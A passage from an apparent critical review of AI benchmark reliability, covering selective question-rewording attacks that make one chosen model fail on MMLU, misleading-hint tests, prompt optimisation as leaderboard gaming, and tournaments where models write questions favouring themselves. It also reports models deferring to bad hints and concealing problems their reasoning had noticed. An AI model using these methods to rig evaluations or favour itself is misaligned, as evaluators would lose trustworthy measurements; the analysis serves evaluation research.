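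People did not do better than the leading models on single attempts. A single human rater, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the 136 final seeds correctly, while the top five models scored 96–98% on all 544 prompts. The human figure is probably too high, because the team used these same human answers to choose the final seeds. People scored 80.3% on the full set of 315 seeds before that selection.

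Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often a person answers all four prompts in a family correctly. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all four right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. The exam therefore shows that models make mistakes on simple tasks, but not that they are less reliable than people.

### What the filter does to the reliability gap

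Kelly and colleagues say that the prompts were chosen to expose blind spots and are not a uniform sample of everyday requests, so a gap of 7.6 points doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra will fail 7.6% of everyday tasks. If only one easy family in ten can make any panel model fail, and Astra never fails on the other nine, its gap over all easy families would be 0.76 points. Kelly and colleagues report how many seeds passed the rule but not how many candidates they tried, so readers can't calculate the real figure from the paper.

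The gap also combines failures on prompts that a model sometimes gets wrong with failures on prompts that it always gets wrong. Family pass@4 gives a model full credit if it solves any one prompt in the family, even if it gets the other three wrong every time. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts. The paper's conclusion that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability is therefore too strong.

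The difference is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose pass@4 and pass^4 are only 0.4 points apart, so it almost always gives either six right answers or six wrong ones. It fails consistently on about 11 of the 544 prompts, and those prompts account for nearly all of its 7.6-point gap. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the two measures are 31 points apart, and inconsistency is a real part of the problem.

Some of the consistent failures could still be faults in the test. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, and only 11 wrong answers on the other three prompts combined. The variant had passed the audit and may be harder than the other three. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures of all 18 models and judged that only 3% of the wrong answers might be defensible. The review did not look for wrong answers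 that the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had accepted.

The filter probably also affects the comparison between people and models. People did worst on seeds about maths and language and best on those about images, while models did the opposite. Kelly and colleagues present this as a difference in what is difficult for each, but part of it could come from how authors had to write the prompts, since every seed had to make a model fail. To stump a model that is good at arithmetic, an author has to write something long or awkward, which also leads people to make mistakes, but an ordinary photograph of overlapping keys may stump the same model.

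### Did the panel favour anyone?

Kelly and colleagues give two reasons to think that the choice of panel did little harm. The first is that none of the 18 ranked models was on the panel, and 16 of them came out after the team had finished collecting prompts. This rules out a direct penalty on target models, but not a penalty on their descendants, which Li found in other benchmarks. Three of the seven panel models were Google's, three were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. OpenAI's newer models took first, second and fourth place. They may simply be better, since Gemini 4 Neon came third despite Google's three places on the panel, but the paper has no test that would separate this explanation from a penalty on OpenAI's rivals.

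The second reason is that models did about equally well on seeds and variants. This is weak evidence, because both had to pass a filter based on model failures. A better comparison would use similar easy prompts that the panel had answered correctly every time.

Selection continued after the panel finished. The team used outputs from the evaluated models to help decide which families to remove in the audit and which variant to drop from each of the others. Unless the audit had flagged a variant, they dropped a redundant one with the highest pass rate. Dropping a variant that a model always gets right leaves that model's family score unchanged, because the variant's pass^4 is 1. Dropping one at random would usually have raised the score a little.

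An appendix lists results for older models, including five of the seven panel models. GPT-5.5 had a family pass^4 of 51.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 24.6%. The direct penalty lowers these scores, so not all of the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra is progress. The weakest panel member, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a pass^4 of 49.2%, so it would fail at least once in four tries on about half of the final prompts. Its failures alone could have qualified many of those prompts for inclusion, which may be why the penalty on the stronger models is so much milder here than in Humanity's Last Exam.

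Google wrote the prompts, generated many of the images with Gemini and used Gemini as the grader, while its own models were among those tested. Kelly and colleagues note that the images and the grader could bias the results. They add that models from other companies did best on the prompts with images, which at least rules out a large advantage for Gemini.

### Private questions

Google has published 112 of the 544 prompts and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them. It runs the leaderboard on Kaggle, its data-science platform. The team chose the public families by sorting the seeds by skill and difficulty and taking those that best separated strong models from weak ones. The public prompts rank the models almost exactly as the full set does, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If a developer trained on the public prompts, its model should do noticeably better on them than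 on the private ones.

But keeping a test private makes wrong answer keys harder to find. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers were public. A rival that suspects a mistake among Google's 432 private prompts can't check. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set, meant to measure how much models have overfitted to the public questions, but Scale Labs doesn't publish scores on it.

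## Rewording MMLU questions so that one chosen model loses marks

A competitor may be able to lower a rival model's score on a test just by rewording the questions. This attracts less attention than changing which questions are included, since the topics, options and answer key stay the same. In October 2025, Dubrovsky and colleagues tried this on MMLU, searching for small edits that make a target model fail while competing models, the reference models, still answer correctly.

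### The condition and the two searches

Let Q be a question whose correct option is y, let Q′ be an edited version, and let M(Q) be the option that model M picks. An edit has to meet two requirements:

- For the target model, M(Q) = y and M(Q′) ≠ y.
- For every reference model, M(Q) = y and M(Q′) = y.

Selectivity over a whole test is the target model's drop in accuracy minus the average drop of the reference models. If the target's accuracy drops by 0.22 and that of two reference models drops by 0.08 and 0.09, selectivity is 0.135. Dubrovsky and colleagues call an attack selective if the target's accuracy drops by at least 0.10 more than that of the others.

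They screened 17 existing attacks on text classifiers and kept two that looked promising. BAE hides a word and has the language model BERT suggest others that fit the gap. DeepWordBug changes characters to make what look like typing errors. Both may edit the question and the instructions, but not the answer options. At each step the program keeps the edit that most lowers the probability the target model gives the correct option, and it stops when another option becomes more probable.

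In an invented example, the question is "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", and the target model gives nitrogen a probability of 0.70. Replacing "makes" with "takes" lowers this to 0.55. Then replacing "most" with "much" lowers it to 0.40 and raises oxygen to 0.45, so the search succeeds because the model's top answer is now wrong. But the second replacement also damages the question, because oxygen does make up much of the atmosphere.

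### Results on three small models

The table shows accuracy on 285 MMLU items after each search. The original scores are in the column headings.

| Target model | Search | Qwen2-7B (0.74) | Llama-3.1-8B (0.69) | Mistral-7B (0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | BAE | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2-7B | DeepWordBug | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BAE | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepWordBug | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
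| Mistral-7B | BAE | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepWordBug | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

When BAE targeted Qwen2-7B, Qwen lost about 63 items and Llama about 26. Qwen went from leading Llama by 0.05 to trailing it by 0.08. DeepWordBug also reversed their order. In every run the target lost more than either reference model, although these searches never queried the reference models.

The main result is inconsistent with a separate table comparing models of different sizes, in which the same BAE search lowers Qwen2-7B only to 0.69. This version of the search doesn't use the reference models, so the two figures should match. The second table may contain a copying error, since 0.69 is also Qwen's score when Llama was the target. But if 0.69 were correct, Qwen would still score well above Llama.

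### Checking the rivals during the search

Dubrovsky and colleagues then had the program test each edit on the reference models as well, and accept it only if the target model answered incorrectly and the reference models answered correctly.

Only three of the six runs have complete results. In those, the target's score fell by 0.13, 0.12 and 0.06, while no reference model's score fell. The ranking didn't change, because Mistral was already last and Llama, at 0.63, stayed between the other two. The remaining runs include scores from a subset of college chemistry questions, but the paper compares them with baselines from the full set. Llama's reported fall from 0.69 to 0.40 as a reference model, for example, may only mean that chemistry is hard for it. Mistral's chemistry score of 0.40 is listed as a fall of 0.02, which would fit a chemistry baseline of 0.42, not Mistral's full-set score of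 0.59.

The best evidence for the constraint comes from pairs of models in the same family. With BAE, Qwen2-7B fell from 0.74 to 0.58, while the smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.58 to 0.62 and overtook it. Qwen2-1.5B hadn't become any better at MMLU. Its score rose because the search kept edited questions that it happened to answer correctly, evidently including some that it had originally failed. Stable or rising scores for the reference models are therefore a selection effect. A fair test would need another model that the search had never used.

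### A model trained to write harmful paraphrases

BAE and DeepWordBug need the target's probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. A second method needs only the target's answers. In this method, a language model called the surrogate writes five paraphrases of each question. A program then scores each paraphrase, giving half the weight to whether the target fails and half to whether the other models keep their original answers.

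Dubrovsky and colleagues trained the surrogate on these results in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate the best paraphrases. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs, each with a good paraphrase g and a bad one b, and trains the surrogate to favour g over b more strongly than it did before. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(g) / π₀(g)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b))])

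Here π is the probability that the surrogate now writes a given paraphrase, π₀ is that probability before training, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The constant β was 0.1. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of g and halves that of b, the loss falls to 0.63.

The target this time was Qwen2.5-7B (though the paper's appendix names Qwen3-8B), which originally scored 0.81. Choosing among paraphrases from the untrained surrogate lowered the score to 0.75, and three rounds of DPO lowered it to 0.71. So more than half of the drop came from picking the worst of several ordinary paraphrases. The ranking again stayed the same, since Llama had started at only 0.64.

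Raising the target's score was harder. It rose by 0.05, to 0.86, but only when Dubrovsky and colleagues gave the target 95% of the weight and so almost ignored the other models. Llama's score then fell by 0.16. That drop would help a developer who wanted its model to look better than Llama, but such a large change in a familiar score could also reveal the tampering.

### Did the edits keep the meaning?

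The program used automatic filters to check meaning and grammar, and the paper describes no check by people. Some of its examples are doubtful because the edits put unusual words such as "altitude" into technical questions and sometimes changed the field "Answer:" to "note". Without "Answer:" in the prompt, a model may not begin its reply with a letter, and it would lose the mark for that alone. The paraphrases seem more reliable, but one changed a question about the use of a device on the Internet of Things into a question about which device is an example of the technology.

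If two rival models still choose the original answer, the edited question probably still has that answer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because MMLU is public and the rivals may remember the original question. The target may also have failed some edited questions because it had memorized the original wording along with the answer. That would be a real weakness that the original test had hidden.

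### How much of the effect comes from searching?

Rewording questions without targeting a particular model also lowers scores. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, including MMLU, and tested 34 models. Accuracy fell, but the ranking stayed largely the same. However, the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so the overall order could hold even if many models with similar scores swapped places.

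Rewording prompts can change the order of models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under differently worded prompts. A model's score typically changed by only 14% of the gap between the best and worst models, but individual models moved by up to seven places because many in the middle had almost the same score. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that a single harmless edit changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

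Their results also show that larger, newer models remain sensitive to wording. The figures below are the percentage points lost to the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

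Romanou and colleagues checked whether their edits preserved the meaning of the questions. Three experts labelled samples of the riskiest edits, a language model judged samples of every kind of edit, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer. But they ran each test only once, so some changes in individual answers may come from randomness in the models' output.

A small change in average accuracy can hide large changes on single questions. *Position* (2025) tested seven small open models and found that accuracy on one question typically varied by 10 to 50 percentage points around its mean across natural phrasings. These variations partly cancel out in an average, but a search can lower the average by picking, for every question, a phrasing on which the model does badly.

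Trying many wordings can by itself produce selective failures, even among equally good models. Suppose three such models know an answer, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing on any new wording. With 20 wordings, there is a 60% chance that at least one makes the first model fail while the other two answer correctly. A search aimed at the second or third model would have the same chance of success.

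Selective failures don't prove that the target has a weakness of its own, although Dubrovsky and colleagues attribute them to deep differences between the models. Comparing equal searches against each model is more informative. With BAE, Qwen lost 30% of its correct answers, Llama 23% and Mistral 20%. The loss common to all three probably comes from being the target, and only Qwen's additional loss could be specific to Qwen. Even this difference may be overestimated, because Qwen became the main target for the later experiments after showing the largest effect.

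It is unknown whether the effect would hold on new questions. Each BAE edit applies to only one question, so a new test would need a new search. The trained surrogate could paraphrase new questions, but the paper describes no separate test set. A developer could defend against both methods by scoring several wordings of each question, all chosen without looking at any model's answers.

### Misleading hints and current models

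Nobody seems to have repeated the selective attack on the leading models of 2026. The closest experiment is *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, which added bad advice to benchmark tasks. For most of the benchmarks, a language model read the task and its correct solution, then wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion beginning "I think…". On Humanity's Last Exam, the suggestion could point to a wrong concept or line of thought, but could not give a wrong final answer.

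The table gives scores in per cent without and with the hint.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 88.8 → 65.8 | 85.6 → 53.8 | 91.4 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 90.0 → 75.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 | 78.0 → 70.8 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
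| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 71.0 → 59.5 | 57.5 → 48.0 | 53.8 → 37.2 | 53.8 → 42.8 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 | 46.8 → 41.5 | 43.6 → 38.5 | 51.8 → 48.5 |
| MCP-Atlas (use of online tools) | 80.0 → 75.2 | 77.8 → 61.8 | 79.6 → 58.8 | 83.0 → 68.1 | 66.9 → 55.0 |

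Scores fell in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and the top-ranked model changed on four of the six benchmarks. The new rankings call for some caution because, on Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received hints it had written itself, while Claude and GPT-5.5 received hints from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude and GPT-5.5 also attempted only a sample of the tasks on several benchmarks.

A misleading hint adds false information to a question, while a good rewording asks the same thing in other words. If a model answers the original question correctly but fails the rewording, its success depended on the wording. A hint leaves the correct answer unchanged but also requires the model to recognise and reject bad advice. Many people would do worse with such a hint too. The drop in score therefore measures how readily the model defers to the user as well as how well it can do the original task.

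In τ²-bench conversations, the Gemini models' private reasoning identified the problem about 92% of the time, but in 23–34% of those cases their replies to the user didn't mention it. A general warning about bad suggestions recovered some of the lost marks. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.0% to 55.1% and returned Gemini 3.7 Flash to slightly above its original score, but it made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

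Wu and colleagues also calculate the drop on only the tasks that a model had solved without the hint, and say that this isolates the hint's effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raises Claude's relative loss from 8.7% to 24.9%. But some of those first-run successes were lucky, so a second run would show some loss even without the hint. Claude must also have solved some questions with the bad hint that it had failed without it, which added about 7 points to its score. The 8.7% figure is the better estimate because it covers all the tasks.

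### Searching for a prompt that raises one's own score

Engineers also routinely search for the instructions and layout that earn a model the most marks, which they call prompt optimisation. The optimiser may rewrite the instructions, add solved examples, or do both, but it doesn't change the model.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how optimising the prompt for each model changes results on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that normally gives every model the same prompt. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, and the prompt optimisers had no access to the test questions. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by 6 percentage points on average and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, OpenAI's o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's usual prompt, but Claude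 led by 80.6% to 78.4% when each model had its best prompt.

Very little of this gain required a search. Average accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 66.2% with a fixed prompt that told the models to reason step by step, and 66.3% with the optimisers' prompts. Claude also led o3-mini on MMLU-Pro with the fixed prompt. The best-prompt scores are slightly too high because Aali and colleagues picked the best of several methods using the test results.

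An optimised prompt can raise a model's score by making its answers easier to grade, without necessarily making the model better at maths. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026), one model solved a problem about planting trees and concluded that Tom had 91 trees left after 10 years. The grader took the last number in the answer, 10, and marked it wrong. The optimised prompt included an instruction to put the final answer at the end, and the same solution then earned the mark. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 81.3% to 93.0%, and it moved from joint third of five models to first.

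Sadjoli and colleagues compared the rankings of five models before and after optimisation on eight datasets, using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order, −1 if every pair switches, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.23. This probably overstates the instability, because with so few models a few small changes in score can alter tau a lot, and they ran each optimisation only once. The evidence also contains errors. Most of the published MMLU scores repeat the GSM8K scores exactly, and on one company dataset the test set contained the examples used for optimisation.

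The most recent study, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), ran six prompt optimisers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles to search for prompts and another 559 to test them. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%, which moved it ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark.

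The optimised prompts improved scores on new puzzles, but they didn't significantly improve the quality of the models' moves in short games against the chess program Stockfish. Flash-Lite's best prompt also lowered the scores of five of the seven other models tested with it. If a leaderboard's organisers adopted that prompt for every model, they would raise Flash-Lite's score and lower those of most of its rivals, much as a selective attack does, although nobody had searched for a prompt that would hurt them.

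### Better measurement or gaming?

The case for optimising prompts is that a shared prompt may suit one model's habits and not another's. When Sadjoli and colleagues tested models on extracting data from delivery notes, one model scored 24.6% with the standard prompt, partly because it returned empty values, and 73.1% after optimisation. A company going by the first score would have rejected the model for a fault that a better prompt could largely fix. Since the company would tune its prompt before using any model, the tuned scores are a better guide to the performance it would get.

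One objection to letting developers choose prompts is that they can tune them for their own model and leave the others with the defaults. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studied this on MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into embeddings, where developers may set their own prompts. The study tried about 40 reasonable prompts per task on six models. When one model used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it could rise from fifth place to third. When the others used their worst prompts, any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last. No public leaderboard would allow this, but a company that publishes its own comparison controls the prompts for every model.

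They call the practice prompt hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, where a researcher tries several analyses and reports one that gives a significant result. Prompt hacking needn't be deliberate, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. For most of the models they studied, the published score was above the model's median score across plausible prompts. They recommend testing each model with several prompts and reporting the spread of scores.

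As with attack success rates, a fair comparison needs equal search budgets, and the test questions must not be used for tuning. Aali and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage gaming unless leaderboards standardise the prompts they allow or report how much searching went into them. Even when all models are treated equally, the organiser's choice of optimiser can decide the winner. The next table shows the chess scores of the three closely matched models, in per cent, under each optimiser.

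| Optimiser | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 31.7 | 31.9 |
| GEPA | 27.0 | 31.5 | 32.2 |
| COPRO | 29.1 | 31.0 | no new prompt |
| BFS | 32.4 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| BRS | 33.2 | no new prompt | 30.6 |
| MIPROv2 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
| SIMBA | 33.9 | no new prompt | 32.7 |

Flash-Lite comes last of the three models with no optimiser, or with GEPA or COPRO, which mainly rewrite the instructions, but first with any of the other four optimisers, which can all add solved examples. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but an organiser who wanted Flash-Lite to win could apply one of those four to every model, keep the test puzzles separate, and publish the whole procedure.

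## SKATE and LivingArena: tournaments in which models write each other's questions

In some recent tests, each model writes problems for the others and tries to solve theirs. Such a contest needs no human authors and can become harder as the models improve, but each model benefits from including questions that favour it. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, encourage such questions. They instruct each model to write the hardest puzzle it can reliably answer, and explain that it wins when its competitors can't answer.

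### A round of SKATE

Every question in SKATE is a short Python program, and the task is to predict what it prints. One program numbers the letters of "hello" from 0 and adds up the positions of the letters whose character code is above 108. The code for "l" is exactly 108, so only the "o" counts and the program prints 4. A model that wrongly includes both l's gets 9.

A game lasts 50 rounds, and each round runs as follows:

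1. Each model writes a program and nine wrong answers. It has three attempts to produce a question that passes the next two steps.
2. Software runs the program. If the program crashes, the attempt fails. Otherwise its output becomes the correct answer.
3. The software turns the question into an embedding, measures its distance from the author's earlier questions, and rejects near-duplicates.
4. All the models answer the question, including its author. They choose between the correct output and three of the nine wrong answers. The software repeats this with other options in another order until the standard error of a model's score on the question is below 0.05.

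For a model that is right half the time, the last step takes about 100 answers. The repetition is necessary because the choice and order of the options strongly affected whether Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered correctly. The rule against near-duplicates is less strict. Gould and colleagues set its threshold by looking at 2,977 generated questions, and say it mostly removes fairly obvious repeats. An author could still use one trick many times in programs that look different.

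### From answers to ratings

Contests of this kind usually convert wins and losses into ratings. The best-known method is Elo, which comes from chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. With K = 32, a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points. A player rated 400 points above their opponent has an expected score of 0.91, so they gain 3 points for a win and lose 29 for a loss.

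SKATE uses TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games. TrueSkill gives each player an estimated skill μ, initially 25, and an uncertainty σ, initially 25/3. Surprising results change μ more than expected ones. The change also grows with σ², so early results count for more than late ones.

In SKATE, each pair of models plays a game on each question. The model with the higher score wins, unless the scores differ by less than 0.05, which is a draw. Six models play 15 games per question, and a model that fails the question can lose to all five others. TrueSkill treats these results as independent, so the published uncertainties are probably too small. Only answers count towards the rating, so writing good questions helps a model only by changing what everyone has to answer.

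### Weaker authors and stronger solvers

In the main game, Claude Sonnet 4 finished with a rating of 30.7. The other five models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, finished between 21.7 and 25.7.

Gould and colleagues then tested whether weak models can examine strong ones. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5) played a game among themselves, and Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 then answered the same questions. Sonnet 4 ranked first and Sonnet 3.5 second, and the ranking barely changed when the two Sonnets joined the game and set questions too. A model can set questions it can't answer because running the code supplies the answer key. The test was fairly easy, though, since the gap between the two Sonnets was the largest between any two adjacent models in the ranking.

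Information about earlier rounds made little difference to the rankings. In a separate experiment, four models played five games. In the first, the models had no information about earlier questions, and in the last they received every question and every model's score on it. Sonnet 3.5 came first and Haiku 3 last in all five. The ratings depend only on answers, though, so stable rankings don't prove that the models learned nothing about writing questions. In the main game, where each model received only its own past questions and its own scores on them, both Sonnets' questions became harder for their rivals as the game went on.

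### Do models do best on their own questions?

To look for self-favouring questions, Gould and colleagues grouped the questions by the model that wrote them and removed those on which that model scored 0.55 or less. Four of the six models then did best on their own questions, and Sonnet 3.5 came close. Haiku 3.5 had no questions left, because it scored 0.55 or less on all of its own. The paper's claim that all the models can write self-favouring questions is therefore too strong.

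The filter also creates part of the advantage. Suppose six equally good models can each answer their own random half of all possible questions and always fail the rest. Whichever model writes the questions, all six score 50%. Keeping only the questions that the author can answer raises its score to 100% and leaves the others at 50%. The author would win again if the models retook these questions, but its lead comes from selecting questions and not from writing them. One could separate the two effects by applying the same filter to other authors' questions. If Gemini does just as well on the GPT-4o questions that Gemini can answer, its lead on its own questions isn't evidence that it writes questions that suit it. Gould and colleagues do not report this comparison.

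Gould and colleagues liken the filter to a system that checks whether it can answer a challenge before posing it. A developer could deliberately enter such a system and have it draft dozens of programs in private, answer each one many times, and submit only those it answers most reliably. SKATE's limit of three attempts would not prevent this, because the limit applies only to submitted drafts. If the rivals' models were publicly available, the system could test the drafts on them too. The gain would be limited, because each model writes only one in six of the questions it answers. An extra 50 points on those questions would raise its average by about 8 points, and rivals could do the same.

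Models also have an advantage on tests they write themselves, even when they aren't told to favour themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests, and divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. This ratio was 0.10 higher on a model's own test than on a human-written one in maths, and 0.06 higher in language understanding. They then varied one part of the test at a time. When a model supplied only the answer key for human-written maths questions, its ratio rose by 0.092, because its answers repeated the mistakes in its key. Its choice of topics added 0.025 and its wording 0.021. These three effects overlap, so they add up to more than 0.10. SKATE avoids the answer-key effect by running the code to get the answers, but a model writing questions can still choose topics and wording that suit it.

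A model gains a further advantage when it also marks the answers to its own questions. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in four languages with little online material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English. When the model that wrote the texts also marked the translations, each model on average ranked itself first. Claude placed itself 0.55 ranks higher than the other two did, and this gap fell to 0.09 when an independent program marked the translations. The choice of marker mattered much less for GPT-4.1 (0.29 against 0.24), so most of its advantage probably came from the texts it had written.

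### LivingArena: questions aimed at one opponent

*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which a model writes questions for one opponent, using that opponent's earlier mistakes, whereas in SKATE each model writes for all its rivals at once. The question writer submits a question, an answer key and a way to check the answer. Three models that are not competing (Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.2) review the submission before the opponent sees the question, and any one of them can reject it. If they all accept it, the opponent answers, and the three models grade the answer by majority vote. The question writer then receives the answer and the grade before writing its next question.

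The points depend on the result:

- If the panel rejects the question, the author loses 1 point.
- If the opponent answers correctly, the opponent gains 1 point.
- If the opponent misses a valid question, the author gains 1 point. This is a hit.

Each match has ten questions. In the first eight, the third hit in the same domain, such as natural science or logic, is worth only 0.5, and any later ones 0.2. Each of the ten models played four games against every other model, with a match in each direction, for a total of 3,600 rounds, so each model wrote 360 questions. The table gives hits and rejections as shares of each model's 360 questions. Utility is the average number of points per question a model earned as author, and accuracy is the share of valid questions it answered correctly.

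| Model | Hits | Rejected | Utility | Accuracy | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.1% | 9.7% | 0.132 | 98.6% | 1688 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 8.1% | 0.119 | 97.4% | 1656 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 10.6% | 0.067 | 96.0% | 1582 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.8% | 10.8% | −0.031 | 96.3% | 1559 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.3% | 13.1% | −0.078 | 97.6% | 1551 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4% | 30.0% | −0.256 | 91.3% | 1492 |
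| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.6% | 17.8% | −0.092 | 84.7% | 1430 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 20.8% | −0.175 | 88.1% | 1401 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.7% | 22.2% | −0.157 | 66.6% | 1322 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1% | 20.8% | −0.178 | 64.7% | 1320 |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered questions well but wrote poor ones. Its utility, the hit rate of 4.4% minus the rejection rate of 30.0%, was −0.256, the lowest of any model. Chen and colleagues read the rejected questions and found calculations that contradicted the submitted answer, and code whose output depended on an unspecified version of the programming language. Sometimes the model that wrote a question identified a flaw while checking its answer but left the question unchanged.

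The two models that came last also ran with the least reasoning. GPT-5.2 ran with none and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with minimal reasoning, while the other eight ran at medium or high. The two models' low ranks may therefore reflect their settings as much as the models themselves. An organiser with a model in the contest could lower a rival's rank by giving it a weaker reasoning setting. Chen and colleagues work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent, but no Tencent model took part.

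### When a risky question pays

Suppose the panel accepts a question with probability q, the opponent misses an accepted question with probability m, and a hit is worth w points. The author's expected points are

q × m × w − (1 − q)

This is positive if m is greater than (1 − q) / (q × w). At full value (w = 1), a question with a 90% chance of acceptance has a positive expected value if the opponent misses it more than 11% of the time. If a hit is worth only 0.5, that threshold rises to 22%. The panel accepted 70% of Opus 4.6's questions, so its opponents would have had to miss 43% of them for it to break even at full value. They missed about 6%. A trivial question such as "What is 2 + 2?" has an expected value of about zero, which is better than seven of the ten models achieved.

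Winning the game requires different reasoning, because the winner is the model with more points over both matches, and Elo counts only wins, draws and losses. The author falls one point further behind whether the panel rejects its question, which loses it a point, or the opponent answers correctly and gains one. Only a hit improves the author's score relative to the opponent's. Both models write ten questions, so if every hit has its full value, the model with more hits wins, however many of its questions the panel rejects.

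This describes the tournament almost exactly. The published figures imply that the discount for repeated hits lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 by half a point each and did not affect the other models. Assuming that the panel rejected questions at the same rate whoever the opponent was, one can also estimate how many hits each model conceded. Ranking all ten models by hits made minus hits conceded then gives the same order as Elo. Opus 4.6 was the worst author but could still finish sixth, because its 108 rejected questions did it no more harm than 108 easy questions would have done.

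A safe question that the panel accepts 95% of the time and the opponent then misses 10% of the time would have an expected utility of 0.045 and a 9.5% chance of a hit. A risky question that the panel accepts 60% of the time and the opponent then misses half the time would have an expected utility of −0.10 but a 30% chance of a hit. The risky question is therefore better for a model's Elo rating, even though its expected utility is lower. Chen and colleagues present Elo as a summary of both roles, but under Elo the only penalty for writing a bad question is a wasted turn.

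### Do the weaknesses recur?

The question-writing models used their opponents' mistakes. After a wrong answer, the next question stayed in the same domain 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. In a version of the contest with less advice about attacking weaknesses, the models returned more often to domains where an opponent had answered wrongly.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the weaknesses were real by using the first two games between each pair to identify domains in which a model had failed, and the last two to test it again with new questions. When the same author returned to such a domain, the model failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% in domains where it had not failed before. With a different author, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%, so the failures don't depend entirely on one author's style.

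But these gaps don't prove that a model has particular weak domains, because poor models fail more often everywhere. Suppose one model misses a third of all questions and another misses 2%, whatever the domain, and each answers two questions per domain in the first games. The poor model will account for most of the domains with a failure. In the later games, the failure rate will be about 31% in domains with an earlier failure and 12% in the others, even though neither model has a weak domain. Chen and colleagues do not describe a correction for each model's overall accuracy. To show a specific weakness, one would have to compare a model's later failure rate in the domains where it failed earlier with its rate in its other domains, and allow for some domains being harder for every model.

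### Agreement with other rankings

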